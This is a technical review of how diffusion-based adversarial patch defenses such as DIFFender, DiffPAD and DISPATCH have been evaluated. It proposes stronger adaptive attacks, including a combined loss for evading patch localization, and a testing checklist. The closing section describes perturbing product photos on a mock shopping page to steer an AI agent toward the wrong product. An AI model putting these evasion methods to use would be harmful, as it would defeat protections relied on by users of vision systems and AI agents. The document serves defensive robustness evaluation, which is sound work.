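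The comparison between DiffPAD and DIFFender is also uncertain. DIFFender's code wasn't available to Fu and colleagues, so they copied its scores, along with those of every other defense, from the DIFFender paper. They ran their own version of the attack only on DiffPAD, using a different random sample of 512 photographs. DiffPAD's lead of 16.4 points under LaVAN is too large to be sampling error, but it could be due to a weaker attack. Running the same attack on the undefended classifier would normally test this, but Fu and colleagues copied those figures too, so the strength of their version is unknown.

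### What identity BPDA measures when a defense cuts out the patch

Fu and colleagues describe their attack as "assuming the output of the defense function equals the clean input". Taken literally, this would produce no gradient, because the clean image doesn't depend on the patch. They must mean the usual identity form of BPDA.

The identity is a poor description of a defense that removes the patch. If x is the attacked image, such a defense returns

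r = (1 − M̂) ⊙ x + M̂ ⊙ p

Here p is the repainted content, and the mask M̂ is 1 where the defense repaints and 0 where it keeps the original. If the attacker changes one pixel x_j of the patch, the output pixel r_i responds as follows:

∂r_i/∂x_j = (1 − M̂_i) · [i = j] + (p_i − x_i) · ∂M̂_i/∂x_j + M̂_i · ∂p_i/∂x_j

The bracket [i = j] is 1 if i and j are the same pixel and 0 otherwise. The first term describes pixels that pass through the defense unchanged. The second describes the effect on the mask, and the third the effect on the repainted content, which depends on the visible surroundings and the shape of the mask.

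Identity BPDA replaces the whole expression with [i = j], which is correct for any part of the patch that the mask misses. But under the mask the first term is zero, so BPDA includes a direct path to the classifier that the defense has removed. It also omits the patch's effect on the mask, which is the attacker's only remaining influence once the mask covers the entire patch.

Suppose a patch lies on the grass beside a dog. DiffPAD finds the patch and paints grass over it, and the classifier outputs "dog". The attacker uses BPDA to calculate how the repainted grass would have to change to make "dog" less likely, then makes those changes to the patch. DiffPAD finds the altered patch and paints over it too, so the classifier receives almost the same image as before. The loss hardly changes, however many times the attacker repeats the step.

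The patch itself does change. The classifier receives nearly the same image at each step, so the gradient keeps nearly the same direction, and repeated steps push many pixels towards the darkest or brightest value allowed. This probably produces a high-contrast pattern, which should be easier for DiffPAD to find. The procedure doesn't reward the attacker for a patch that escapes detection. This is an inference from the protocol Fu and colleagues state, since they don't describe how their patches developed during the attack.

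The attack can still exploit mistakes in the mask. If DiffPAD's window is slightly misplaced and leaves a strip of the patch exposed, BPDA gives the correct gradient for that strip. DiffPAD's accuracy was 4.1 points lower under AdvP and 5.8 points lower under LaVAN than on clean images, and such leaks may explain part of the drop. The attack thus measures how often localization fails by accident and how much damage a patch can do when it does.

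Exact gradients alone wouldn't be enough to attack DiffPAD. Its thresholds make the derivative of the mask zero almost everywhere, so an attacker who differentiated exactly through the defense would get a zero gradient for a fully masked patch.

DIFFender at least partly addresses this. Its evaluation used a straight-through estimator, which would have been unnecessary if BPDA had replaced the entire defense with the identity, so some of the gradient probably passed through the localization stage. But neither DIFFender paper specifies which parts of the defense BPDA replaced, and the result depends heavily on that. If the gradient skipped the diffusion network, the attacker would have learned little about which patterns the network reconstructs consistently.

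Even with good gradients, the classifier's loss may be a poor guide to evading localization. A patch has to escape the mask and fool the classifier at the same time. Early in the attack, the pattern can't yet fool the classifier, so uncovering part of it doesn't help the attacker, and the loss provides little signal for escaping the mask.

### Removal explains the scores better than randomness does

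Kang and colleagues attribute part of DIFFender's success to the diffusion model's randomness and suggest that JPEG compression fails because attackers can easily obtain its gradients. Their own results point to a different explanation. The table shows the robust accuracy, in percent, of four defenses they tested with BPDA. Two cut out the patch, and two process the whole image.

| Defense | Random? | Cuts out the patch? | Inception-V3, AdvP | Inception-V3, LaVAN | Swin-S, AdvP | Swin-S, LaVAN |
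|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | no | no | 0.4 | 15.2 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| DiffPure | yes | no | 10.5 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 26.2 |
| SAC | no | yes | 84.2 | 65.2 | 92.8 | 84.6 |
| DIFFender | yes | yes | 88.3 | 71.9 | 94.5 | 85.9 |

DiffPure's performance collapsed even though it is randomized and has a long denoising chain. SAC has neither property, but it came within 7 points of DIFFender in every column. Removing the patch is associated with a gain of at least 50 points, and randomness with a gain of at most about 20.

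The remaining gap between SAC and DIFFender comes largely from repainting. When DIFFender blanked the masked area instead of repainting it, it did slightly better than SAC on Inception-V3 under LaVAN and the same or slightly worse in the other three comparisons. Its localization was still random in this version, but this gave it no clear advantage over a deterministic network.

Easily obtained gradients also can't explain why JPEG compression failed if BPDA replaced them with the identity. More likely, the patch survived compression and reached the classifier, so the identity was a good approximation. Fu and colleagues come close to this explanation when they suggest that gradients are easier to approximate for subtle changes to the whole image than for drastic local ones. But if so, the attack on DiffPAD used a worse gradient than the attack on JPEG compression, which partly explains DiffPAD's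 higher score.

Zheng and colleagues found that an adaptive attack designed for SAC bypasses it easily. They tested it on object detectors instead of classifiers, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, SAC scored 84% or more under AdvP with BPDA despite this weakness, so DIFFender's 88% doesn't rule out a similar one.

### DISPATCH's attack on its own localization

Ma and colleagues are the only developers of the three who gave the attacker an explicit reason to avoid detection. Because DISPATCH replaces the areas that regeneration changes most, the attack adds a second term to its loss:

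L = L_attack + α · mean ‖δ − δ̃‖

L_attack is the loss of the original patch attack, δ is the patch and δ̃ is the regenerated patch. Minimising the second term, weighted by α, favours patches that regeneration leaves unchanged.

They applied this to two attacks that hide people from the detector YOLOv3. AdvPatch optimises the pixels of a printable patch directly, while NatPatch uses an image generator to produce natural-looking patches. The table shows mean average precision, where a lower score means a more successful attack.

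| α | AdvPatch, no defense | AdvPatch, DISPATCH | NatPatch, no defense | NatPatch, DISPATCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.498 | 0.903 | 0.707 | 0.840 |
| 0.5 | 0.761 | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.845 |
| 1 | 0.802 | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.864 |
| 5 | 0.857 | 0.904 | 0.826 | 0.868 |

Every adaptive attack did slightly less damage to DISPATCH than the ordinary attack in the first row. Ma and colleagues' examples suggest why. As α rises, DISPATCH marks less of the patch as adversarial, so the evasion partly works, but the patch also loses most of its effect on the detector.

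Ma and colleagues conclude that the two goals conflict. Neither loss settled within 5,000 iterations, and the gradients of the two losses pointed in broadly opposite directions almost throughout. This is evidence of a trade-off, which counts in DISPATCH's favour, but it is weaker evidence that no damaging patch exists. Unless the gradients are exactly opposite, some direction still reduces both losses. The gradients would also oppose each other at the best possible compromise, where doing better on one goal would mean doing worse on the other, so their opposition doesn't show how good that compromise is for the attacker.

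The second term also keeps pushing for a smaller change after the patch has escaped the mask, which weakens the attack. To escape, a patch only has to fall into the group of pixels that changed less. The weights were also fairly coarsely spaced. The smallest weight above zero, 0.5, already raised the undefended detector's precision under AdvPatch from 0.498 to 0.761, and Ma and colleagues report no results for weights between 0 and 0.5.

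A patch could also turn into a different pattern during regeneration and still hide the person. To find such a patch, the attacker would have to measure the detector's loss on DISPATCH's final output. L_attack seems to measure it on the original image, since Ma and colleagues describe it as the loss of the original attack. They also don't explain how they carried the gradient of the second term through the diffusion model. If they treated δ̃ as fixed at each step, the attack would have pulled the patch towards its latest reconstruction without accounting for how changes to the patch would alter that reconstruction.

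### An independent benchmark of DIFFender

Zheng and colleagues compared eleven defenses, including DIFFender but not DiffPAD or DISPATCH, on eleven object detectors. They produced 94 patches with 13 attack methods and applied each patch to 1,000 images from INRIA-Person and COCO. For the main comparison, they trained the patches against undefended detectors.

The table shows average precision for detecting people, in percent. The bottom row summarises how the defenses fared in separate adaptive tests.

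| | No defense | SAC | DIFFender | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92.70 | 92.70 | 86.55 | 91.41 | 89.41 |
| Hiding attacks, average | 30.74 | 60.88 | 56.23 | 76.12 | 76.53 |
| Hiding attacks, worst case | – | 20.62 | 11.98 | 40.99 | 55.79 |
| Adaptive attack | – | easily bypassed | less affected than NutNet | largely unaffected | more affected than DIFFender |

DIFFender had the lowest average score of the nine defenses in the main comparison, even though the patches were not designed to defeat it. It also lowered precision on clean images more than any other defense. On the YOLOv7 detector, it scored 56.53% under attack, compared with 65.14% with no defense.

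Poor localization would explain these results. Across five representative attacks, DIFFender's masks overlapped the real patches by only about 8% to 14% (intersection over union). A mask with low overlap can still help, since NutNet reached only 13% to 44% and protected the detectors best. But much of DIFFender's benefit on ImageNet came from finding the patch, and here it seems to have missed many patches or marked large areas of background.

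The version of DIFFender that Zheng and colleagues tested may also differ from the original. The released code was incomplete, so they rebuilt the defense from the paper and the available parts, as they explain in the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025). They don't describe retuning its prompts for detectors, and in the infrared tests of Wei and colleagues, the defense had needed changes before it worked well with pedestrian detectors. Zheng and colleagues also set a harder task by putting a patch on every person in the picture, whereas Kang and colleagues tuned DIFFender on single patches covering 5% of an image.

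*AntiStyler* (2026) reports a second set of independent results, using the code from DIFFender's public repository. The three patch attacks, on COCO photographs, were again made without regard to the defense. With the detector Faster R-CNN, DIFFender raised mean average precision (mAP) under attack by 2.4 to 4.0 percentage points, while PAD raised it by 10.6 to 13.7. With DETR, another detector, DIFFender lowered mAP under attack by 2.1 to 7.2 points. On clean images, it lowered mAP by 13 to 18 points with both detectors. *AntiStyler* presents a competing defense, so its developers had an interest in the outcome, but Zheng and colleagues got similar results with a different version of the code. DIFFender's performance on ImageNet evidently doesn't carry over to object detection without further work.

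### Does randomness hamper the attacker?

Zheng and colleagues repeated the original papers' adaptive attacks on five defenses, including SAC, NutNet and DIFFender, and designed new ones for the others. PAD relies on a large segmentation model called SAM. They considered SAM's gradients impossible to trace, so they trained patches to blend in with their surroundings instead. They plot the resulting scores in a chart but give no numbers in the text.

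They conclude that complex or random defenses are relatively robust. They think DIFFender held up better than NutNet because the diffusion model's randomness makes an adaptive attack hard to train. Results from purification give this some support, since robust accuracy fell sharply once attackers knew the random draws.

But an attack that is difficult to train may also have stopped too early. Zheng and colleagues ran their test independently, but they used the DIFFender developers' own attack method. They don't report whether more iterations or more EOT samples would have lowered the score. Without that check, the result could mean either that no better patch exists or that the attack failed to find one. DiffPure had looked robust because earlier attacks missed stronger perturbations, which evaluators later found by using better gradients.

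Their explanation for PAD has the same weakness. SAM is a neural network, so gradients can pass through it, although PAD may process SAM's output in ways that have no useful derivative. An attack that avoids SAM altogether is weak evidence of how PAD would fare against one that approximates those steps. DIFFender's average precision was already 20 points below NutNet's before the adaptive attack, so its smaller drop doesn't necessarily make it the safer choice.

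The benchmark therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that the adaptive attack DIFFender's developers proposed works less well against DIFFender than the one NutNet's developers proposed works against NutNet. It can't show how much of that difference comes from the defenses and how much from the attacks.

### Full gradients and what they would cost

None of these tests clearly backpropagated through every step of a diffusion defense against patches. The attack on DiffPAD bypassed the defense in the backward pass, and the descriptions of the other attacks leave unclear how much of the diffusion model their gradients covered. *AntiStyler* describes its attack procedure more explicitly, but its defense removes visual style and doesn't use a diffusion model. The attacks first made patches smoother, then included the gradients of the style-removal stage, and finally those of the whole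 defense.

Compute may have been the deciding factor for DIFFender. *AntiStyler* reports that DIFFender takes 7.6 seconds to process an image. Under the same assumptions as the earlier DiffPAD estimate, attacking one image would take about 17 GPU-hours, and attacking 512 would take around 8,700. Compute is a weaker explanation for DISPATCH, which is far faster. Attacking only DIFFender's short localization stage should also take a manageable amount of compute.

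## Which findings about purification apply to patch defenses, and what would test them properly?

Tests of diffusion purification showed mainly that an attack with poor gradients makes a defense look stronger than it is, and this also applies to patch defenses. The robust accuracies measured for purification don't apply, because DiffPure passes a cleaned version of the attacked pixels to the classifier, whereas DIFFender and DiffPAD delete those pixels if they find them. The robustness of DIFFender and DiffPAD therefore depends mostly on whether an attacker can hide a patch from the localization stage, which the published tests have barely examined.

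### What patch defenses share with purifiers

Fu and colleagues built DiffPAD on the same published family of ImageNet diffusion models that Lee and Kim attacked in their tests of DiffPure. DiffPAD's first stage also works as a purifier. When Fu and colleagues left out patch detection and used PGD to change the whole image slightly, Inception-V3 classified 51.1% of images correctly, compared with 64.6% with DiffPure and 0.2% without a defense. They describe no attempt to adapt these attacks to the defenses, so attacks that use gradients through the full defense would probably lower the scores for both defenses.

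Both kinds of defense also use random noise, and their developers tested both with BPDA. Defenses that don't use diffusion can have the same problems. Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-examined nine defenses that run an iterative computation on each input in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), and found that the reported accuracy was too high for all nine. The developers of one had argued that gradients through its optimization were too hard to calculate. Croce and colleagues differentiated only through its final pass, and accuracy fell from 34.5% to 5.6%. The developers of ADP, the older purifier that Lee and Kim also attacked, had used identity BPDA although the defense was differentiable. With exact gradients averaged over 200 runs, ten attack steps reduced its accuracy from the reported 69.7% to 33.7%.

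DiffPAD also uses guidance similar to that which made GDMP less robust. At every step of the first restoration, it corrects the image to agree with a shrunken copy of the input, which still contains the patch. Unlike GDMP's output, this restoration never reaches the classifier and serves only to locate the patch. However, the restored patch may resemble the original too closely for DiffPAD to detect a difference.

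DiffPAD shrinks the image fourfold, which mainly removes detail finer than about four pixels. A patch made of smooth shapes and broad areas of colour would keep most of its content in the small image, and the restoration would reproduce it. A patch 57 pixels wide has room for about 14×14 blocks, each four pixels wide, or roughly 600 colour values. It is unknown whether that is enough to fool a modern classifier, but smooth changes were very effective against DiffPure.

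### What changes when the defense deletes the patch

Once the mask covers the whole patch, the attacker can influence only which area the defense erases and repaints. DiffPure does not erase the attacked pixels, so its large drop in robustness against full-gradient attacks is weak evidence about patches that a defense has masked correctly.

A patch attacker also controls far fewer pixels. A patch covering 5% of a 256×256 image contains about 3,300 pixels, while an attack on DiffPure can change all 65,536. But the patch attacker can change each value by any amount. If the values typically change by half of the full range, the total change, measured as Euclidean distance, is about seven times the maximum allowed by a limit of 4/255 per value over the whole image. This larger, more concentrated change is harder to remove with noise but easier to find.

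Binarization and DiffPAD's window search also block exact gradients through the mask. This makes the attack harder to implement but doesn't prevent a patch from evading the mask, since the attacker can use smooth approximations or gradient-free search.

Zheng and colleagues offer a better argument for patch defenses. They argue that some defenses look for properties a patch needs in order to work, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch. Tests of DISPATCH fit this argument, because patches that changed less during regeneration lost most of their effect on the detector. If the argument held for all patches, deleting them would offer protection that purification can't.

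*IAP* (2025) is evidence against such a general rule. Its attack chooses both the location and the pattern of a patch to make it hard to see. The researchers made these patches against an undefended classifier, with "toaster" as the target class, then passed them through six patch defenses, including DIFFender and DiffPAD. *IAP* reports high success rates against all six, while patches made by the method of Brown and colleagues succeeded 0% to 46.8% of the time, depending on the defense.

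The attack was designed without taking the defenses into account, so an attack designed against them should succeed at least as often. We can't tell from a success rate which stage of a defense failed, but a patch that barely differs from its background was probably never masked, because it has little unusual detail for DIFFender to reconstruct differently each time and adds little to DiffPAD's restoration error.

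### A missed patch and a bad repair

When localization misses the patch, the length and randomness of the restoration offer no protection. DIFFender may never start its long denoising chain, and DiffPAD will usually repaint an unpatched part of the scene and leave the patch in place. A patch that changes less than the busiest part of the photograph could both survive and cause DiffPAD to erase part of the object, which would also help the attacker.

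A defense can also find the patch but repair the image badly. The mask may leave a strip of the patch exposed, the diffusion model may continue the pattern from that strip, or the repainted area may resemble an object of another class. An attacker needs gradients through the long restoration chain only to exploit such errors. Preventing the defense from locating the patch takes less computation and leaves the whole pattern in place to fool the classifier.

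An attacker can differentiate through DIFFender's localization on ordinary hardware. Each of its six estimates takes one network call and doesn't depend on the others, so the attacker can backpropagate through them one at a time and add up the gradients. This needs memory for only one call, and there is no long chain in which the gradient could vanish.

DiffPAD's localization makes 20 calls in sequence, so attacking it requires checkpointing and takes about half the computing time of attacking the whole defense. The corrections between calls have an exact formula that the attacker can differentiate. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* already combines checkpointed gradients with PGD and with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. To use either against a patch defense, an evaluator would have to restrict the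 updates to the patch and replace the thresholds on the backward pass.

### Attacking the mask and the classifier together

Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the complete defense with a simple loss and adding terms only when necessary. An extra term is probably necessary here, because the classifier's loss barely changes with the patch while the mask covers it. They also recommend a consistent loss, in which a better value always means a stronger attack. The loss that Ma and colleagues used against DISPATCH isn't consistent, since it can improve as the patch becomes harmless.

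One way to avoid this is to minimise

L(δ) = E_ξ[ ℓ(f(g(x_δ, ξ)), y*) ] + λ · E_ξ[ max(0, s − b) ]

Here x_δ is the image with patch δ, g is the complete defense with random draws ξ, f is the classifier, and ℓ decreases as the classifier's output approaches the attacker's chosen class y*. The patch's detection score is s, and localization ignores the patch when s is below b. The second term is then zero, and only the patch's effect on the defended classifier matters.

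For DIFFender, s could be the largest averaged difference inside the patch, and b could be the binarization threshold. For DiffPAD, s could be the number of patch pixels above its fixed threshold of 9, and b could be the highest such count in any window that doesn't touch the patch. The attacker should try many values of the weight λ, including very small ones, and keep the patch that works best against the real defense.

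The thresholds and the window search still need smooth replacements. A steep S-shaped curve can replace a threshold, and a weighted average over all window positions can replace the search for the best one. Athalye and colleagues found that such replacements should be used only on the backward pass, because using them on the forward pass as well made their attacks much weaker or completely ineffective. They also warn that BPDA often needs more iterations because each step is only approximate.

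For defenses that involve long computations, Athalye and colleagues also suggest searching only among inputs that the defense leaves unchanged. The attacker writes the patch as h(z), the output of an image generator h, and optimises z instead of the pixels. If the diffusion model reproduces the generator's images faithfully, localization has little to detect.

DISPATCH's results suggest that this could work. NatPatch, the attack that uses an image generator, did less damage than AdvPatch when the detector was undefended but more when DISPATCH was in place, although neither attack took the defense into account.

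### A checklist for testing a patch defense

The guidance of Athalye, Tramèr and Croce and their colleagues, together with the later work on purification, suggests the following checks:

1. Include ordinary patches made against the undefended model. An adaptive attack should do more damage than these, and if it does less, the attack is probably faulty. When an ordinary attack fails, test its most damaging patch anyway, because some software returns the unaltered image instead.
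2. Use exact gradients through the diffusion network, and approximate only the operations that have no useful derivative.
3. Increase the number of iterations, restarts and EOT samples until the score stops changing. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 iterations, as each attack required.
4. Repeat the attack with fixed random draws. This separates the protection that comes from randomness from the protection that comes from finding the patch.
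5. Test every finished patch on several fresh runs. Report the average, the majority result and the share of images that the defense gets right every time, since some attackers can resubmit an image.
6. Add attacks that need no gradients, including some that see only the final label.
7. Enlarge the patch until the attack always succeeds. If it never does, the attack needs improvement.

The published tests fail some of these checks. Every adaptive attack on DISPATCH did less damage than the ordinary version. Croce and colleagues saw the same pattern in AID-purifier, a defense that uses a second network to recognize attacked images. Its developers' adaptive attack combined the classifier's loss with the second network's output, much as Ma and colleagues combined two goals. It was no more effective than an ordinary attack. A more direct attack reduced accuracy to 43.8%, below the 49.3% that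 the classifier achieved without the defense.

Another warning sign is that DIFFender held up worse against an attack without gradients than against one that uses them. Athalye and colleagues suspect a gradient problem when this happens. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, Inception-V3 with DIFFender kept 53.5% accuracy under RHDE, the sticker attack that needs no gradients, but 88.3% under the adaptive AdvP attack. Without a defense, AdvP was by far the stronger attack.

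Position may explain part of the reversal, since RHDE can search for a spot where the sticker hides something important, while AdvP used a random position. But a white-box attacker can search for a position too. If both attacks may cover the same area, the best white-box attack is at least as strong as RHDE, so 88.3% overstates how well DIFFender would withstand that attack.

Croce and colleagues give an example of such an attack. One defense's developers had reported 79.2% robust accuracy. With 10,000 queries per image, RayS, an attack that sees only the final label, reduced this to 66.6%, the same as the classifier scored without the defense.

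The check with very large budgets needs adjusting for patches. When an attack makes small changes to every pixel, the evaluator raises the limit on their size. A patch has no such limit, so the evaluator can only enlarge its area. Ordinary robust accuracy then becomes misleading. It falls even if the attack is otherwise ineffective, because a huge patch hides the object and a huge mask erases it.

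Attacks that aim for a particular wrong class avoid this problem. If the patch covers the whole image, the attacker can submit a photograph of the target class, such as a toaster, which a good defense should leave recognizable. An attack that does worse than this photograph is failing for technical reasons. For smaller patches, a plain square of the same size shows how much accuracy the classifier loses just because part of the object is hidden. Without this comparison, we can't tell why DIFFender's accuracy fell as patches grew.

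### A worked example with web pages

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, published in November 2026, carries out several of these checks on purifiers. An AI agent has to choose one of five products on a mock shopping page, and the attacker alters the photograph of a wrong product to make the agent choose that product. Much like a patch, the photograph covers only a small part of the page (about 6%), but the attacker can change each colour value by at most 64/255.

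The attack used checkpointing to compute exact gradients through every denoising step. It ran for 60 iterations and averaged over two fresh noise draws per iteration. For every page, the researchers made one perturbation pixel by pixel and another from smooth changes. They took the worst of three results, from these two perturbations and a third made without knowledge of the defense. The table shows percent accuracy on 60 pages.

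| Defense | Attacker doesn't know the defense | Attacker knows the defense |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Purifier with a fixed noise level of 0.2 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| Divide-and-Conquer with more noise | 89.2 | 80.8 |

The Divide-and-Conquer purifier adds more noise to the areas that get the most attention from the agent's model. The noisier version raises the noise level in the remaining areas. Rescoring the three purifiers with 32 fresh noise draws changed their results by at most 2.6 points, so lucky draws can't explain the losses.

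The researchers then continued the attack on 20 pages to 180 iterations and added a restart. Accuracy fell from 95% to 80% with the fixed-level purifier and from 97.5% to 95% with Divide-and-Conquer. Using eight noise draws per iteration instead of two made no further difference to the fixed-level purifier, so its 15-point drop came from the longer search rather than better averaging.

With only 20 pages, the 15-point drop amounts to three pages, and its 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 30 points. The pages also seem to have been unusually hard to attack. After 60 iterations, the fixed-level purifier had 95% accuracy on them, compared with 50.8% on the full set. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose them. If they were mostly pages from the full set on which the first attack had failed, the longer attack might lower the overall score by only about 5 points. Even so, the drop shows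 that 60 iterations were too few, and 180 may not have been enough either. The study therefore treats its scores as upper limits.

It also tested larger perturbation limits on ten pages. Accuracy barely changed between 8/255 and 24/255, but at 128/255 it fell to 35% with the fixed-level purifier and 30% with Divide-and-Conquer. This drop suggests that the attack's gradients are useful. But even at 128/255 a black pixel can become no lighter than mid-grey, so a test for patches would have to remove the limit altogether.

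Some defenses use the attacked image itself to estimate where or how strongly to act. Removing Divide-and-Conquer's mask made no clear difference to its accuracy. SSNI, the purifier that chooses a noise level for each image, raised that level by only about 1% on photographs with smooth perturbations. It kept 56.7% accuracy against attackers who didn't know the defense, compared with 75.0% for a fixed noise level that was equally accurate on clean pages.

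Neither method was designed to find patches. DIFFender and DiffPAD do find them, which clearly helps against the attacks tried so far, but their masks also depend on pixels the attacker controls. DiffPAD's comparison with a shrunken image seems likely to miss smooth patterns like those SSNI failed to detect, so these patterns are a good starting point for an adaptive attack.
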